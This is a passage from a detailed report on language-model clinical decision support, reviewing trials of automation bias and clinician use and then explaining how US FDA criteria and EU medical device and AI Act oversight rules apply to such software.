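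In an emergency department trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, the main difficulty was getting doctors to open the software. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes the four-week trial. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that it followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the software. Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study (Yesil, 2026).

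Use also fell within each shift. Each additional hour at work reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. A doctor with a 68% chance of using it at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance after four hours and about a 13% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the overall decline in use to fatigue during shifts, but that cannot explain why use was lower in the fourth week than in the first, unless doctors were working longer shifts by then. They may have found that the software added little to what they already knew. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were not significantly faster with the software. Doctors had about three times the odds of using it for radiology consultations, which suggests they chose tasks where they expected it to help.

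Low use of the software isn't always a mistake. It would be one if tired doctors skipped it in the cases where they most needed it, but click counts can't show whether this happens.

### Do clinicians and AI together beat either alone?

Clinicians usually perform better with AI than without it, but the combination often does worse than the AI alone. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. Fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse.

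In a well-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Averaging a physician's score with the model's would have produced a larger gain than physicians got from using the model, so they apparently ignored or misread much of its output.

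The same group's later trial had a more positive result. According to Rahdari and colleagues' summary, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients, such as which tests and treatments to choose, and those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than those without. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so it is unclear whether the physicians improved on its answers.

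In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

In the group that did best, the model was right in 80% of cases. The radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model about 92% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Out of 100 cases, they would therefore:

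- lose about 6 of the model's 80 correct diagnoses by rejecting them
- reject 14 of its 20 wrong diagnoses, which helps only if they then find the right one

To beat the model, the radiologists would have to diagnose at least 7 of those 14 cases correctly. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases and the radiologists still rejected 8% of its correct diagnoses, they would lose about 8 correct diagnoses and gain at most 5, so the team would do worse than the model even if they corrected all of its errors. As software improves, clinicians have to become more selective about when they disagree with it, or their review will make the final diagnoses less accurate than the software's own.

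This calculation counts every error equally and assumes that the doctor and the AI have the same information. On a ward, a doctor can ask the patient questions, notice that the patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests, or reject advice that is medically correct but impossible for the patient to follow. Written cases leave out most of these advantages.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, although the results were inconsistent. This fits the mammogram experiment. Experienced clinicians need the advice less and resist it better when it is wrong, so a hospital might see both the largest benefits and the largest harms among its junior staff.

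### The Kenyan trial and patients' outcomes

Few studies have tested whether decisions that look better on paper lead to better health. A trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured both the quality of decisions and patients' health. Between April and July 2025, it randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without GPT-4o, and followed their patients for 14 days.

Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the model, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher. The main outcome was treatment failure, which a panel assessed for each patient:

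| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the model, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. This reversal plausibly arose because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients had a clinician with the model and 24 had one without it. At another, the figures were 90 and 585. If some clinics had sicker patients, the raw totals would be misleading, so it makes sense to adjust for the clinic and the clinician.

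The difference was not statistically significant, even after adjustment. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in rare events such as deaths.

Several things could explain why better diagnoses did not clearly reduce treatment failure. About 98% of patients did well without the model, which left little room for improvement, and clinicians often followed only part of its advice. The clinics already audited their care regularly, so the model might help more in places with lower standards. The diagnoses may also have improved less than the ratings suggest. Experts judged them from the notes, which were more complete with the model, so the same diagnosis could have looked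 better supported.

The trial found no difference in how often feverish patients received antibiotics, but average spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient. That is more than the $0.04 per visit it cost to run the model, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

### Do explanations help?

Spitzer and colleagues tested the common expectation that doctors will spot a flawed AI recommendation if they can see the reasoning behind it. They compared a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns of the table give ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation was also correct.

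| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this in comparison with the ranked list but not with the diagnosis alone, since radiologists shown the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown only the diagnosis.

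Some of the gain may have come from better advice. Asking the model to reason step by step changed its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, but another analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured it. Twenty cases, with only four or five wrong answers in each of these two formats, are too few to show whether better advice explains part of the gain.

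Even a ranked list, which resembles how doctors normally think about a diagnosis, may mislead them. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop looking for a sixth option because a list of five looks complete. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations can increase trust in both correct and incorrect recommendations.

Explanations also can't help if clinicians don't read them. In the antibiotic study, clinicians opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, and when they did, the explanation took up about a quarter of the time they spent on the case. In a study by Rahdari and colleagues, 12 clinicians questioned the advice more when they saw the reasoning as a diagram, or when they had to write to the model as if referring a patient to a specialist. Researchers still need to test whether either format helps clinicians catch more errors.

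### Showing how reliable the advice is

Another remedy is to show the clinician how far to trust each recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw the model's general accuracy on medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light.

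Physicians who had the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most promising result for any remedy here, because the trial measured physicians' reasoning rather than their opinion of the software. We can't tell from the trial which part of the display helped.

The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. This sensibly avoids relying on the first model's confidence, since research that Tang and Chen review found that medical models' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. But an independent model may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, while natural errors could be harder to catch because models trained on similar material may make the same mistake. Showing clinicians a green light in those cases might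 be worse than showing them no light.

Clinicians may also dislike a display like this. Those who worked with Rahdari and colleagues objected to probabilistic language, so a simple colour may be more acceptable than a percentage.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a doctor commits to an answer before seeing the software's, the software cannot influence her initial judgment, and any disagreement gives her a reason to look again. The Swedish screening trial showed doctors the software's marks only after their initial judgment, but did not test the effect of this order separately.

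There is also evidence against withholding AI suggestions until doctors have formed their own view. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis and had little effect afterwards. Doctors who have made up their minds may dismiss good advice along with bad. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested suggestions offered while physicians were still questioning the patient. Its results support giving help early but also include a sign of over-reliance.

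The better order probably depends on which error a hospital most wants to avoid. Showing the software's advice early makes sense when the main danger is that a doctor will never think of the right diagnosis. For the pneumonia patient, the doctor already knows the options, and the danger is that she accepts a confident recommendation without asking about the allergy. It would be reasonable to have her ask about the allergy before she sees the software's choice.

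### Where written cases may mislead

Almost all of these experiments used written cases, and they differ from practice in ways that could make automation bias look worse or better than it is.

Wrong advice was far more common in the experiments than in Kenya, where about 4% of the red alerts were wrong. It made up 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study and half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the first Pakistani trial. The experiments could underestimate the problem, because a doctor who sees several errors in an hour may become suspicious, while one who has seen weeks of good advice may stop checking. They could also overestimate it, because researchers choose errors that matter and look believable, while many real errors may be trivial or absurd.

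A written case also ends when the participant answers. On a ward, a pharmacist may question the order, or the doctor may reconsider if the patient doesn't improve. But participants in an experiment usually have time to think without interruption, and they know that someone will mark their answers.

Experiments also tend to put the advice where participants will see it. In the emergency department, doctors had largely stopped opening the software by the end of the month. Wrong advice cannot mislead a doctor who never reads it, so automation bias measured in experiments may be a poor guide to how often a rarely used tool misleads doctors.

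In practice, clinicians do not always catch a machine's errors. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models and infectious diseases, describes a study of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the machine's automatic reading wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the error in about a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. Those machines were much simpler than a language model.

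### Loss of skill

An hour-long experiment cannot show how years of using AI affect clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills. They cite a 2025 observational study at several centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which raised this concern about endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). Because the study was observational, changes in patients or working conditions might explain some of the effect. The evidence is still limited, and nobody has shown the same effect for prescribing or for diagnosis with language models.

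The concern is still serious, because clinicians need skill to catch errors. The mammogram experiment gives a rough idea of how much skill matters, since very experienced radiologists coped with wrong suggestions much better than inexperienced ones. A radiologist who loses practice will not simply become a beginner, but a trainee who has always worked with AI might never develop the judgment that protected the experienced group.

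A hospital could easily miss such a decline. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the model is right in 80 and radiologists reject 14 of its 20 errors. If they diagnose 10 of those 14 correctly, the team gets about 84 cases right. If years of reliance reduce that 10 to 5, the team gets 79 right, slightly fewer than the model alone. The radiologists still override the same number of recommendations, so their override rate would not reveal the decline.

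Loss of skill would also weaken the usual fallback when software fails. In the Swedish trial, two radiologists read the scans that the software could not score, but this works only as long as radiologists can still read mammograms well without help. To check this, a hospital would have to regularly give its clinicians some cases without the software and compare their answers with confirmed diagnoses. It should start before it introduces the software so that it has a baseline.

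## What do US regulators expect of decision support software?

In the US, whether decision support software counts as a medical device depends partly on a clinician's ability to check its recommendations. A device's developer must meet the FDA's requirements, which can include getting clearance or approval before selling it. If the software is not a device, the FDA does not review it before hospitals use it.

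In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act changed the legal definition of a device to exclude several kinds of software, including some decision support software. The FDA explains how it interprets this exclusion in guidance issued on 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from 6 January.

### The four criteria

Software is Non-Device CDS only if it meets all four criteria in the law.

| Criterion | What the law requires | How the FDA interprets it |
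|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The developer does not intend the software to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from other measuring equipment | Repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, but a single blood glucose result is not |
| 2. Medical information | The software displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines | Well-understood and accepted sources should support the information's relevance to the patient's care |
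| 3. Recommendations | It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | It should offer options, and should not give a specific directive or replace the professional's judgment |
| 4. Independent review | It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them | The decision should not be urgent, and the software should disclose its inputs, methods, evidence and any gaps in the patient's data |

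Only the middle column is law. The FDA describes its guidance as non-binding, and a developer may use another approach that satisfies the law. But a developer who does so risks a dispute with the FDA, which decides whether to take action.

The criteria apply to each function of a product separately, so one product can combine an exempt drug-interaction checker with a regulated image analyser. Software that satisfies the criteria is still a device if it meets the legal test for the highest-risk class, and the health secretary can bring other exempt software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

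The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate prescriptions as examples of Non-Device CDS, provided the clinician can review the basis for them. Many of the alerts that doctors routinely override therefore need no FDA clearance.

The boundary between a single result and a pattern is less clear. The FDA considers hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings a pattern when software uses them to detect that a patient is deteriorating, even if the readings come from the health record. It also considers repeated troponin tests over 24 hours a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily metabolic panel and suggests several intravenous fluids can be Non-Device CDS. This panel includes creatinine, so the pneumonia patient's two kidney results probably count as ordinary medical information.

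### What changed from 2022

The main change since the FDA's previous final guidance on decision support, from September 2022, concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still considers that such software fails the recommendations criterion, because a specific output directs the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not plan to enforce requirements that legally apply.

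Enforcement discretion is weaker protection than the exemption in the law. The law excludes Non-Device CDS from the definition of a device, and the FDA cannot change that by rewriting its guidance. Software under enforcement discretion is still a device, so its developer depends on the agency keeping its current policy.

The guidance also has no test for when only one option is appropriate. In one example, software may present a single diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". In another, the software recommends a specific antibiotic, although many infections have several suitable antibiotics. A developer might take the antibiotic example as permission to recommend the best of several drugs, but that would go beyond the FDA's general rule.

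Developers can avoid this uncertainty by showing a list, which the FDA accepts even when the software ranks the options. However, among the US radiologists described earlier, those who saw a ranked list were the most likely to follow wrong diagnoses. The FDA's preference for lists may therefore encourage a format that makes clinicians more likely to follow the software's mistakes.

Under the guidance, the FDA also no longer considers urgency under the recommendations criterion, but it still does under the independent review criterion, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). This makes little practical difference, because software that fails either criterion is a device. The 29 January version of the guidance corrected two pages that still contained the older policy's references to time-critical decisions.

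### Why urgent decisions fail the independent-review criterion

The FDA reasons that urgent decisions leave clinicians too little time for review. It also expects automation bias to increase then, because clinicians cannot adequately consider other information.

The FDA cites only one source for this effect, a paper from a 2004 aeronautics conference. The claim is plausible, but the experiments on wrong AI advice described earlier did not compare urgent decisions with less urgent ones. The main reason to treat software for urgent decisions differently is simply that reviewing its advice takes time.

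Several of the agency's examples come in pairs, in which a change in urgency changes how it would treat the software:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA intends to regulate as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of a future cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
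| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during an operation or hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

These examples do not establish a fixed time limit. The FDA also considers software time-critical if it predicts hospital admissions for heart failure from daily measurements, although a doctor might have a day or more to respond. A doctor treating a stable pneumonia patient usually has minutes or hours to choose an antibiotic. That should be enough time to check a recommendation, but the guidance does not make clear whether the FDA would consider this decision time-critical.

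A product that fails the criterion, such as a sepsis alarm, can still be sold if it meets the requirements for medical devices. This seems reasonable, because the FDA can then examine software that clinicians have little time to check themselves.

### What the software should show

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- its purpose, and the clinicians and patients it is for
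- the information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how it reaches recommendations, the data behind the method, and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

The clinician should also be able to identify the underlying sources, such as a guideline and its date or version, and see how the software applied them to the patient. The FDA expects this even if the software is complex or its method is a trade secret. To avoid information overload, the FDA advises developers to show the most important information first and make further detail available.

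In one of the agency's examples, software tracks how far patients with the lung disease COPD walk each day and suggests follow-up options. It qualifies partly because it alerts the clinician to days with missing data and to large variations between days. In another, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it doesn't qualify because the clinician can't tell which parts of the record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the advice.

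These demands are hard for a language model to meet. It can write a convincing explanation of why amoxicillin suits a patient, but the explanation may not reflect what produced the recommendation. Links to the kidney result and the guideline passage would be more useful, because the doctor can check them without trusting the model's account of its reasoning. She would still need to know about any evidence the model left out.

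When sources conflict, such as an allergy entry and an old note, the FDA's guidance does not specify whether software should choose between them, display both, or defer to the clinician. A conflict could reasonably count as one of the unknowns that the software should disclose. The FDA also says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". It would be hard to argue that software met this standard if it relied on the pneumonia patient's amoxicillin note and hid her allergy entry.

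The FDA's guidance covers conflicting guidelines less well. A developer could follow its advice on naming sources by giving the guideline and its version. The doctor could then see where the recommendation came from, but she might not learn that another current guideline recommends a different drug.

### The antibiotic case under the four criteria

Suppose the hospital's software reads the guidelines and the pneumonia patient's chart, including the radiologist's written report of her chest X-ray. It then lists suitable antibiotics with the sources for each, including the conflicting allergy evidence, and the doctor has time to review them. This version appears to meet all four criteria, but it would fail the inputs criterion if it analysed the X-ray itself. The FDA gives a similar example, a list of order options for adults with symptoms of pneumonia.

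Changing one feature at a time can change the result:

| Version of the software | Criteria it fails | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several suitable antibiotics and shows the basis for each | None | Non-Device CDS |
| Recommends one antibiotic, the only appropriate option | Recommendations | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Recommends one antibiotic when others are also appropriate | Recommendations | Device, with no clear enforcement discretion |
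| Lists several antibiotics but hides the evidence behind them | Independent review | Device |
| Recommends one antibiotic and analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Inputs and recommendations | Device |
| Detects sepsis and sounds an alarm | Recommendations and independent review | Device |
| Gives its recommendation to the patient | Recommendations | Device |

Enforcement discretion may not apply in her case because the two guidelines recommend different first-choice drugs. If both guidelines are current and both drugs are suitable for her, more than one option is clinically appropriate. To stay within the exemption, a developer would do better to show both drugs, even if the hospital has good reasons to prefer one. The software could still follow the hospital's policy by ranking the preferred drug first.

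Faruq and Deoras confirm that the FDA's own antibiotic example fails the inputs criterion once the software analyses spectroscopy data. Spectroscopy can help identify bacteria by how a sample interacts with light, and the software fails because this method produces a signal. Showing the doctor more of the evidence would not fix the failure, because it comes from the kind of data the software analyses.

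If the patient's condition worsens, her doctor may suspect sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Software that detects sepsis and sounds an alarm fails two criteria, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. Software that only lists antibiotics for immediate treatment doesn't give a specific output, but it still fails the independent review criterion because the decision is urgent. The same list could therefore be exempt when she is stable and regulated when she is critically ill, so the developer has to decide in advance which situations the product is for.

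Software that sends its advice to the patient fails the recommendations criterion because the law refers only to health care professionals. The FDA counts nurses and pharmacists as professionals, but not patients or family members. Under separate policies, the agency does not enforce device requirements for some patient software. The insulin-dosing tool described earlier went through FDA clearance as a device.

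### Has the FDA gone too far, or not far enough?

The law covers software that provides recommendations to a professional. It sets no minimum number of options and does not exclude urgent decisions, and in ordinary English a single recommendation is still a recommendation. A developer can therefore argue that the FDA has added limits that Congress did not write.

This objection is stronger against the FDA's policy on single recommendations than against its policy on urgency. A doctor can check one recommended antibiotic against a guideline as easily as she can check the first of three, so the number of options has little bearing on whether she can review the advice. Time is more closely connected to the law, because software can hardly enable a review that nobody has time to do. But some urgent advice is quick to check. If software recommends stopping a drug and shows a dangerously high potassium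 result beside it, the doctor might confirm the problem within seconds.

Enforcement discretion makes the dispute less important for developers in practice but does not settle the legal question. It may also give them an odd incentive to add a second, less suitable drug to the screen. That could move a product from enforcement discretion to a legal exemption without making its main recommendation any safer.

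Critics can also argue that the law is too lenient. It requires developers to intend that clinicians can review a recommendation, but not to show that they do. Clinicians in the British antibiotic study, for example, rarely opened the AI's explanations. Software could provide every document the FDA recommends, and most doctors could still accept its advice without reading any of them.

The FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion. Testing can show whether clinicians can find and understand the evidence, but participants may be more careful than doctors on a busy ward. The exemption also does not depend on the software's accuracy. A hospital therefore can't treat Non-Device CDS status as evidence that the advice is good or that its doctors will notice when it is wrong.

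### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The four criteria determine whether decision support is a device, but not how the FDA should evaluate a device that generates text. In August 2026 the agency asked for public comments on this in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not draft guidance, does not change policy, and leaves open whether the approaches it discusses would need new legal powers.

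Generative AI creates difficulties because it accepts open-ended requests, gives variable answers and may change after an update. To assess the risk of a function, the FDA suggests two scales. One is how independently the software acts. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists four levels:

| Level of independence | How it might apply to the pneumonia patient |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Summarises her kidney results |
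| Action-directing | Tells the doctor to order a particular antibiotic |
| Action-taking with clinician supervision | Places the order under a doctor's supervision |
| Fully autonomous | Orders the antibiotic without a doctor's involvement |

The other scale is how much harm a wrong output could cause if somebody relies on it. An error in a summary of clinic opening hours would usually matter much less than an error about a penicillin allergy. Risk increases with both independence and severity, partly because people have fewer chances to catch an error when the software is more independent.

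The boundaries between levels can be hard to draw. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of the paper, the FDA thinks non-directive and action-directing outputs may lie on a continuum. A chatbot might start with general information about pneumonia and end by telling a patient which drug to take. The agency is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk, since patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable.

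### Escalating too little or too much

The discussion paper covers software that decides when a patient needs more care. If the software fails to refer a patient who needs it, treatment may be delayed. Referring a patient who does not need it may lead to unnecessary tests and leave less time for other patients.

Suppose 1,000 patients use a symptom checker and 20 of them need urgent care. Two versions of the software might perform as follows:

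| | Patients sent to urgent care | Patients in need whom it missed | Patients sent unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 200 | 1 | 181 |
| Version B | 50 | 5 | 35 |

Version A misses four fewer patients but sends 146 more to hospital unnecessarily. It is the better choice if missing one patient is worse than about 37 unnecessary visits (146 divided by 4), which is probably true for a possible heart attack but may not be for a mild rash. A regulator that counted only missed patients would favour software that sends everybody to hospital.

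The deferral rule described earlier involves the same balance, so the FDA's severity scale needs to account for harm in both directions. A single rating for how bad a wrong answer could be may hide the difference between versions A and B.

### Testing before and after release

According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering an approach to testing based partly on how medical trainees are assessed. Developers would first test a device's medical knowledge, communication and safety on benchmarks, then confirm its performance in a clinical setting. For some devices, this might involve past patient data or a "shadow" trial, in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it. Others might need a prospective clinical study.

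The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the developer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring might include repeating benchmark tests and having clinicians review a sample of outputs. This approach would suit software that changes often, but the first patients would bear more of the risk. Monitoring helps only if someone has the authority and means to stop the software when its performance declines.

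Updates are a particular concern when a product depends on another company's language model, because a newer model may do worse at some tasks, as in the Verily study. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that the FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The agency also asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to changes in the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information for manufacturers to refer to in their applications.

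Covington points out that the proposal does not explain which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the two scales relate to the existing device classes. Developers of pneumonia software that uses a language model therefore still have to check it against the four criteria, and they cannot use the two scales to predict what evidence the FDA would want.

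MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. This seems to conflict with the clearance of the insulin-dosing tool, which includes a language model. One possible explanation is that a fixed calculation, not the language model, determines the dose.

### After the comment deadline

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 3 November that the agency planned to develop a policy. Formal guidance may take much longer. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance followed years later. In the meantime, developers may learn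 what the FDA expects from its decisions on individual products.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, responded in detail in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two scales as a way to think about risk, but wants objective criteria and worked examples because companies might otherwise classify similar products differently. It also asks the FDA to count the harm from both kinds of escalation error.

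The Chamber wants the FDA to decide whether software is a device before assessing its risk, and not to treat generative AI as decisive. That sequence follows from the law, since the agency's device rules do not apply to software that the law excludes. The Chamber also objects to treating all software for patients as riskier, and contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is sensible, but many patients would be less able than a doctor to notice an error in either tool.

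The Chamber's warning about sharp category boundaries is also somewhat persuasive. If a small change in how a company describes its product greatly changes which rules apply, the company may design the product to fall under the looser rules instead of reducing its risk. The existing policy on single recommendations already has this problem. However, the Chamber represents companies that would bear the cost of regulation, and its comments give only one side of a debate that also included patients and providers.

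### Certification of health record systems

Decision support can also come under federal rules for electronic health records, whether or not it is a device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record systems. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, required certified systems to give users information about the decision support tools that came with them. For predictive tools, the rule listed 31 items of information, including the intended use, the training data and measures of performance.

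This rule complements the FDA's criteria because it gives hospitals information about tools that the agency may never review. However, it dealt mainly with each tool in general, so the pneumonia patient's doctor could know how well a model performed in testing without knowing that it had ignored the patient's allergy entry.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these transparency requirements as part of a broader reduction in its certification rules. Hospitals should check whether the proposal has become final before they rely on receiving the information.

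Congress may also change how the FDA and ONC divide their work. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act, which would specify which AI health products each agency oversees. Higher-risk tools would face stricter review, and the FDA could evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026 and does not yet change any developer's obligations.

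## What do European Union and British rules require of human oversight?

In the EU, decision support software usually remains a medical device even if a clinician can easily check its recommendations, whereas in US law the ability to review them helps to exclude software from device regulation. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires that human oversight be possible. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies on device rules and the safety standards of the National Health Service (NHS).

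### How decision support becomes high-risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a patient. In 2017 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Snitem* that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses. The Court was interpreting an older directive, but the MDR kept much the same definition. A program that only stores records or searches a library of guidelines normally falls outside the MDR.

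Under Rule 11 of the MDR, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in risk class IIa by default, IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A literal reading would put a lot of prescribing software in class III, since many drugs can occasionally kill. Under non-binding EU guidance, the class therefore also depends on how ill the patients are and whether the software merely informs a decision or largely determines it.

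Manufacturers of medical devices in class IIa or above need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to examine devices. Article 6(1) of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require such an assessment.

A fixed drug-allergy rule may be a medical device without being an AI system, because the AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules people wrote. A language model that recommends antibiotics would be both a medical device and an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. The change makes little difference to software that is itself the device.

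### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the current text, lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first column of the table paraphrases them, and the other two suggest how a developer and a hospital might respond in the pneumonia patient's case.

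| The overseer must be able to | What the developer could build | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A notice that few patients in the tests had failing kidneys | Show doctors errors the software has made locally |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A prompt to ask about the penicillin reaction before the recommendation appears | Give doctors practice cases that include wrong advice |
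| Interpret the output correctly | A label that explains what "90%" refers to | Check that doctors read the label as intended |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | An order screen that accepts a different drug | Make sure that nobody discourages justified overrides |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A control that returns doctors to ordinary prescribing | Decide who may use the control at night |

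Article 14 names automation bias, particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which includes nearly all decision support. But the clause requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency, not that they resist it. In the first Pakistani trial described earlier, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

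Treating a warning on the login screen as enough to satisfy the clause would be a poor reading of the Article as a whole. The Article also says that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, and a warning that doctors routinely dismiss is unlikely to do so.

### What the hospital must do

In the AI Act, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Article 14 allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the software and measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out. The provider therefore has to consider conditions on the ward before it sells the product, even though it doesn't control the staffing there.

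Article 26 gives the hospital duties of its own. As the website *EU AI Act human oversight* points out, Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also:

- use the system according to its instructions
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
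- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

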